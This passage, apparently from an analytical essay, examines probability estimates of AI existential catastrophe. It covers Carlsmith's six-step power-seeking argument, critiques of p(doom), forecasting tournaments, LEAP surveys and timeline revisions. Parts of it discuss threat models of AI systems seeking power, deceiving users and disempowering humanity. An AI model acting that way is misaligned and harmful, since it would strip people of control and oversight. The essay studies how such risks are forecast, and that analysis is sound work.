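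| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave reasons for each number. At the third step, for example, he expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he thought that testing, regulation and fear of liability would keep many doubtful systems out of use. At the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without changing the individual steps.

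The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Someone who gives each of the six steps 90% gets 53%, about ten times Carlsmith's answer, though 90% doesn't look extreme for any one step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Uniform values of 46% and 86% per step would give the same two totals. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

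The chain is useful for finding out where people disagree, though the 5% is not worth much as a measurement. A reader who is now certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 can raise the first probability to 100%, which brings the total to 7.9%. A critic can also challenge a single step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the idea that agents with almost any goal will find it useful to gain power. It argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. A reader who accepts this might halve the probability of the third step, which would halve the total.

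A group of superforecasters later went through the same steps and put the overall risk at 1%. They gave the fourth step 25%, the fifth 5% and the sixth 40%, so they differed from Carlsmith mainly about what would happen after dangerous systems were in use. Those three numbers alone multiply to 0.5%, which is less than the group's overall estimate. This mismatch can occur without anyone making a mistake, because the person with the middle answer at one step may have an extreme answer at another.

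### Whether long chains understate the risk

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky warned against this kind of estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump would have to survive and given each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

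Yudkowsky thought people go wrong in three ways, the most important being that they estimate each step without properly assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before we know which is true, each safeguard seems to have a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. But if the first fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance of failing, and if that fails too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct chance that all three fail is therefore 36.5%. Yudkowsky added that even people who know to make this adjustment adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through it.

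People may also forget that an outcome can come about without every listed step. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so each extra step lowers the total even when it adds no real obstacle. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give an event more than 53% if it has six steps, or more than 12% if it has twenty. To reach 95% with Carlsmith's list, a person has to average over 99% per step, which sounds overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to found, points out that such chains may be more persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy, as readers of the Sequences have.

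These are real mistakes, but multiplying probabilities is not itself a fallacy. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the name lets critics dismiss an estimate just for having many steps. One quoted a Good Judgment Project participant who said its top forecasters routinely split questions up this way. Silver's failure is also only one case. titotal notes that the obstacles Silver listed were genuine, and that ignoring them would have meant overrating earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led the polls for a while and then faded.

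Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He redid the estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test because he was already used to his six numbers and had tried to keep the versions consistent. His better reply was that a short argument can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen without some of his steps, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

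*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make: overestimating the chance of something by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40%. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, and the writer chose 5% because anything lower felt overconfident, the right total is about 5%. Sceptics divide the problem into steps that must all happen, while worried writers divide it into routes that would each be enough, so the usual error on each side favours the conclusion that side already holds.

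### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith used a single number for each step, though he was unsure of all of them. Some people argue that, because of this uncertainty, the risk is probably much lower than the usual estimates suggest. The mathematical reason, which titotal mentions, is that multiplying many numbers with independent errors tends to give results spread over several orders of magnitude, most of them low.

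Suppose that each of six independent steps has a true probability of either 30% or 90%, and we can't tell which. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 4.7%. But there are 64 equally likely combinations, and the risk is 2% or less in 42 of them. It is above 15% in only 7, including one where it is 53%. Most of the results are small because a low probability at any step reduces the product, and a high probability at another step can't make up for it.

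We would therefore probably be in a low-risk world, but that doesn't mean 4.7% is too high. Someone who has to bet before learning which combination is real should use the average over all 64, which is 4.7%. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to study. If most of the danger comes from a few bad combinations, finding out whether we are in one of them is worth a lot of effort.

The result also depends more on the assumption that the steps are independent than on anything else in the calculation. If the six probabilities are all high together or all low together, the average risk rises from 4.7% to 27%. Whatever makes AI hard to align would probably also make it hard to correct later, so the errors in a chain like Carlsmith's are unlikely to be independent. This is Yudkowsky's point about conditioning, and it is a good reason not to trust simulations that draw each step at random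 from different people's answers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The most thorough critique of p(doom) is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to people making them for research or private decisions. They argue that a government that forbids companies to release AI models openly takes something valuable from people who may not share its fears, so it owes them a justification they could accept. They ask whether any p(doom) estimate comes with such a justification.

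Most risk estimates are justified by past cases. An insurer looks at similar drivers, and even if the choice of comparison group changes the answer by 20%, the estimate is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock, of the Good Judgment Project, has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency change. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

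This is the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that Bayesians, who sometimes treat this as a problem only for frequentists, face it too, since a person choosing a prior must also decide what the event resembles. Having plenty of data doesn't always help. In a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, the number of deaths followed a regular curve. titotal extended that curve to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the data cover only three orders of magnitude of deaths and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

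A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can use the thousands of small impacts on record to work out how often large ones happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this method depends on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

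Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters can only offer their judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times as high as that of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found that the participants were speculating much as anyone else would.

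### Two forecasters nobody can tell apart

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so may overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

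G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the questions. F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is of the order of ε on those questions, and so of the order of ε² averaged over all of them. Individual scores vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so the typical error in an average over N questions is √(0.1/N). This error must be smaller than about ε² to detect F's advantage, so N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million questions. Under the Brier score, which is even less sensitive to small probabilities, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect whether a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks.

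The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Most of the luck in the comparison comes from F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the unlikely events, and about 100,000 questions are enough to give F a 95% chance of getting the better score. If an organizer asks only about events with true probabilities below 1%, such as a huge earthquake in a particular region next week, about a thousand questions are enough. An organizer can therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate rare risks.

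No such test can show whether a person who is accurate about earthquakes is also accurate about AI. The main obstacle is again the lack of comparable cases, and the huge numbers strengthen the argument less than they seem to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the cause. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom must prove their case. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, as a commenter under their essay pointed out. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger,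 which is itself a confident forecast about an unprecedented situation.

### The defence of stating a number

Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, since they object only to using the numbers for policy. Alexander argues that everyone already says things like "we probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and listeners will want to know how unlikely a landing is. A speaker can say "very" or "extremely" unlikely, but 5% is clearer, and a space agency may need to act differently at 5% than at 25%.

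He answers the complaint that giving a number implies too much knowledge by arguing that a probability doesn't indicate how much the person giving it knows. The same is true of ordinary answers. He would answer "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism, which many excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever had reason to study. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask that separately.

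Alexander then considers the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, giving an impeachment a 17% chance. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that the 17% still isn't a real probability, Alexander proposes calling it a "shmrobability" and using it in exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI destroys humanity before 2100 is 20%.

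The example works for impeachments because Samotsvety have been right about many similar questions. Nobody has shown that Alexander's 20% has any of the same properties. He concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but he thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He also says that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

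That last argument can lead people to mistake caution for evidence. titotal imagines asking a friend whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance about AI is likewise no reason to put the risk of catastrophe at 5% rather than 0.05%.

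Other defenders of forecasting say that a probability is most useful when it changes. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. Commentators at the time were contradicting one another. Similarly, two people with very different estimates of AI risk can say in advance how much a large AI-assisted cyberattack would change their minds. If one of them is repeatedly surprised by what AI does, others can take that into account. These defenders also point out that critics who call the risk "negligible" are making a vague estimate of their own.

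This is a good defence of AI forecasting in general. It supports p(doom) less well, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements, and their question would be settled within a year or so. A cyberattack would be evidence about one part of the problem, and people disagree about how that part bears on extinction.

### Whether events could correct a p(doom)

An essay from the Cosmos Institute rejects p(doom) because it says nothing could show such an estimate to be wrong. The essay contrasts p(doom) with a calculation by the London merchant John Graunt, who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the records, but a p(doom) of 30% is compatible with both a disaster and a good outcome. Followers of Karl Popper go further and deny that theories have probabilities.

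The objection that a probability of catastrophe is compatible with either outcome would apply equally to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. We trust weather forecasters because we can check their forecasts on hundreds of other days, so the difficulty is again the lack of comparable cases. Events could also favour one estimate over another. If humanity is doing well in 2100, someone who put the risk at 5% will have given that good outcome 95 times the probability that someone who said 99% did. This would be strong evidence about which of them understood AI better. But it would barely help to decide between 1% and 0.01%, and it would come much too late to guide policy.

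The essay is more convincing about evidence that we can get now. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users in a test, or whether training it to misbehave in one task makes it misbehave in others. But no tested model turns such results into a probability of extinction, whereas in an epidemic scientists can estimate deaths from hospital admissions using models they can test. Cosmos Institute is also right to complain that people defend the number as a rough way of speaking and then use it to calculate where to spend money, which calling it a "shmrobability" doesn't justify.

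### Ranges, and what the numbers can support

One proposed compromise is to give a range, which can convey information that a single number hides. Suppose one person thinks the risk is about 5% however AI turns out, while another thinks there is a 5% chance that catastrophe is nearly certain and a 95% chance that there is no danger. Both have a p(doom) of about 5%, but only the second expects research to change that estimate dramatically. Still, someone choosing between two actions needs to know how much weight to put on each end of the range, and those weights produce a single number again. A range from 1% to 40% is a more honest report of Carlsmith's uncertainty than 5%, but it is no easier to check.

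In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested a different way to limit the damage from a bad estimate. He contrasted two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the situation, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any one of them, especially an uncertain one, can sway the outcome. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was good for generating and discussing ideas, but preferred cluster thinking for the final decision.

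The difference matters for AI because the stakes are so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and if one also counts everyone who might have lived in the future, even a tiny probability outweighs all other concerns. A sequence thinker has to accept this result or find a mistake in the model, while a cluster thinker can treat it as one serious consideration among others, such as how often confident predictions of disaster have failed, what would be lost by adopting a policy if the danger is small, and whether the policy could be reversed. But nobody can say exactly how much weight each perspective should get, so it is harder for others to find mistakes in a cluster thinker's decision.

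Some objections do count against stating any number. A person whose answer would fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question changes form has no settled opinion for the number to express. theviolethour, in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, compares this to sitting down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. Such a player should ask how the game works before calculating odds. People who haven't thought about how AI might cause a catastrophe, or what might prevent it, are in much the same position.

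The objections about reference classes and track records show only that nobody should treat a p(doom) as a measurement, or defer to someone just because they are good at predicting elections. Before deferring to long-range forecasts, theviolethour argues, we would need to know why forecasters do well on short-range questions and have reason to think the same causes will still apply in the distant future. But someone who has thought the matter through, as Carlsmith did, tells people more by saying 5% and giving reasons than by saying that the risk is "significant".

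Another commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk from asteroids near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a disastrous mistake. Similarly, a p(doom) may be low because the person giving it expects governments and companies to take precautions. A government needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and a single overall probability doesn't contain that information.

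Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The first commenter on their piece sensibly asked that the policies also make sense if the risk is high. Safety tests for the most powerful models plausibly meet both conditions, because they cost little compared with the harm from even a 0.1% risk, and a government can require them without deciding between 0.1% and 10%. Halting AI development for decades would sacrifice so much that whether it was justified could depend on which figure is closer to the truth, and no existing method can settle that.

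## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve can often be checked within a few years, but nobody can yet check a p(doom). Many people have published both, so we can at least see how accurate their progress forecasts were in the cases where the outcome is known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these dangers could change one another's minds.

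The tournament had four stages. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

The organizers couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar explains in a summary of the AI results written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The more accurate those predictions were, the better they scored. The organizers paid bonuses to those who predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations.

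These were the median forecasts of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

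The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's later attempt at a closer collaboration between people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and people who put it at 0.12%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find participants' continued disagreement puzzling if they were Bayesians weighing evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. This would explain why the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and why they overestimated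 how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is better evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger is decades away would also give extreme forecasts only for distant dates.

There were also more mundane reasons. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered waiting more than a week for replies and working in teams of about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup.

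Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. This may not be a reason to trust low estimates, because skill at predicting other people's forecasts is not obviously a sign of knowing what AI will do. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

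### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Overall, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

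| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

It is safer to treat these four results as closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models lies behind them all. The experts had considered that surprise two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four questions had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the results about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

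Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both sets of questions, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Their average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust them on either subject.

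The typical participant was far more accurate than educated members of the public, but did not beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts worked much better than relying on one person. The median may have beaten predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. A trend line is therefore the best starting point for forecasting a measured quantity two or three years ahead, and departing from it requires a good reason.

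### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the olympiad

Some members of the rationalist community had estimated the probability of the same olympiad result. In November 2021, Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did, and they chose the olympiad as something they could both predict. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the 2025 contest could win gold, while Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that an AI would have that ability by the end of 2025. Christiano had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal, as he recalls in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

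In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

The logarithmic score gives a 50% forecast a penalty of 1. Yudkowsky's penalty is at most 2.6, Christiano's is 3.6, about the same as the tournament experts', and the superforecasters' is 5.4. Yudkowsky did best, but he too had thought the result unlikely. Christiano had agreed beforehand that success would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, meaning a likelihood ratio of 2. By that ratio, someone who started with even odds on which of them understood AI progress better should now be about 67% sure that it is Yudkowsky.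 That is a modest shift after nearly four years, and a single question can't shift opinion much more when both people gave the outcome a low probability.

The exchange is a good example of the habit at its best, because Christiano also wrote down what he would learn. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Bayes' theorem then fixes what a failure should have done. His 25% has to equal the average of the two possible later credences, each weighted by how likely he thought it was:

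0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

This gives x = 23.7%. He expected failure, so failure should have lowered his estimate only slightly. The same rule means that people should never be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move, because they should already have made any change they can predict.

### Legg's fixed date and the AI 2027 revisions

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it even odds of arriving by then. His forecast now looks better than the view that the idea was absurd. But his unchanged date could mean either that events went as he expected or that he wasn't adjusting for them.

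The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts and explained why. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

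Only part of the change came from new AI systems. The forecasts relied on measurements by a group called METR of how long a software task AI can reliably complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The project added results for three new models, but it also switched to a revised version of METR's measurements and analysed the existing data further. For these reasons, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

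Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks with 80% reliability to completing one-year tasks, because a new Claude model had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. His date moved by about eighteen months in all, so up to a third of the change may come from a judgment that nobody can check. The share is probably smaller, because the project's model allows progress to speed up, which makes the last doublings quicker.

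The forecasters moved their dates later partly because of new results and partly because they came to think that AI tools had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than their scenario assumed. Lifland had been wary of the original model from the start. Its median for a similar milestone was December 2028, but he published 2030 as his own to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

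Later in 2026 the project added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, but the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

The *AI 2027* team also compares its scenario with events. In the first-quarter update, they estimated that actual progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later in the year they put it at 70% to 90%. They had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and the public to be paying more attention. On the pace of AI, they have been much closer than the tournament's superforecasters. They also deserve credit for revising in both directions, because forecasters who only ever revise in one direction have probably been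 reacting too slowly.

### How the wording changes a date

Changing only how a question is asked can also move a forecast by decades. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some researchers when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 40 years away. They asked others how likely such machines were within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%, which implies a considerably later date for a 50% chance.

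Small differences in what researchers were asked to forecast mattered even more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the same group, the forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. A year earlier, the forecast for every task had been 2060. News reports emphasized this 13-year drop, which was much smaller than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

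The same kind of instability appeared in the survey where estimates of extinction risk fell sharply once people answered in the form "1 in X". Most of the researchers had presumably never worked out a date before someone asked for one. Their answers show that they took the possibility seriously, but the exact year depends heavily on the questionnaire. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer, because the wording should affect them about equally each time.

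### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began making such comparisons in June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Each month it surveys more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched what had happened. A forecast of a vote share is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Critics including titotal pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report.

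In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low estimates noted that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years, or argued that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent new ones. Those with high estimates often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that one problem was close to being solved.

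Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. A base rate from the decades when only humans worked on the problem was a poor guide to what AI would do.

Even so, the sceptics may score very well for 2027. The prize rules require at least two years to pass after a solution is published, so LEAP can't count this one before late 2028. Scores on the 2027 question will therefore mostly reflect whether forecasters had read the rules. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had noticed the two-year requirement. He gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

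The panel's forecasts for AI tests have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. But something similar happened the next spring, when experts forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. They expected it to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

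Panelists have begun to raise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how they rated the importance of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale, in spring 2026 and nine months earlier. The experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups now most often compare AI to electricity.

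The median expert on the panel still expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. AGI here means AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, at no more than five times the cost. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median panelist considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI only by about 2057. Kokotajlo expects AI at least as capable before 2030. The panel's recent record in forecasting AI test results is a reason to suspect that its dates are too late, though an AI could do well on tests without being able to do every job.

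*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June that asked panelists how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups contain different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. The difference may only reflect who signed up in 2022.

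The next survey, in June and July, used the same two scenarios to ask about benefits. Experts expected Americans to live to 85 on average in 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Such pairs of forecasts show what people think AI will change, but at most one forecast in each pair can ever be scored.

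### Short-range accuracy and extinction

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various long-run risks, although the tournament's organizers had hoped that good short-range forecasters would lean one way about extinction. With so few questions, many of them unrelated to AI, a weak connection could easily go undetected. But the results give no support to people who dismiss AI risk because superforecasters do, or to those who think the superforecasters' mistakes about AI tests have proved the worried experts right.

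Resolving more short-run questions may not do much to show whose long-run forecasts are right. The participants most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people give an event similar probabilities, its outcome has a likelihood ratio near 1 and favours neither person much. For example, if AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' median forecast over the AI experts' by a factor of only 1.003.

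A survey after the tournament helps explain why. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts 2%. When the organizers told them to assume AGI arrives by 2070, the medians for human extinction rose to 1% and 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is progressing much faster than expected can therefore raise their estimate about fourfold and still be far below the experts' estimate.

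Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed. Sceptical teams wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Worried teams replied that a capable AI would have many possible weapons and might need to succeed only once. Scores on mathematics and programming tests don't bear directly on this disagreement. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The result may make one group's forecast look worse than the other's, but it will again be about how fast AI arrives.

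## Outside views, steelmanning and other ways of handling disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued about AI risk for months, and few of them changed their minds. By contrast, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians who start from the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Members of the rationalist community knew his theorem well but drew conflicting advice from it.

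### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other make their credences common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

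In his example, two people think every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. The one who gets heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who gets tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, they learn less from the numbers, because three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3. They may then have to announce revised credences several times, but they will eventually agree.

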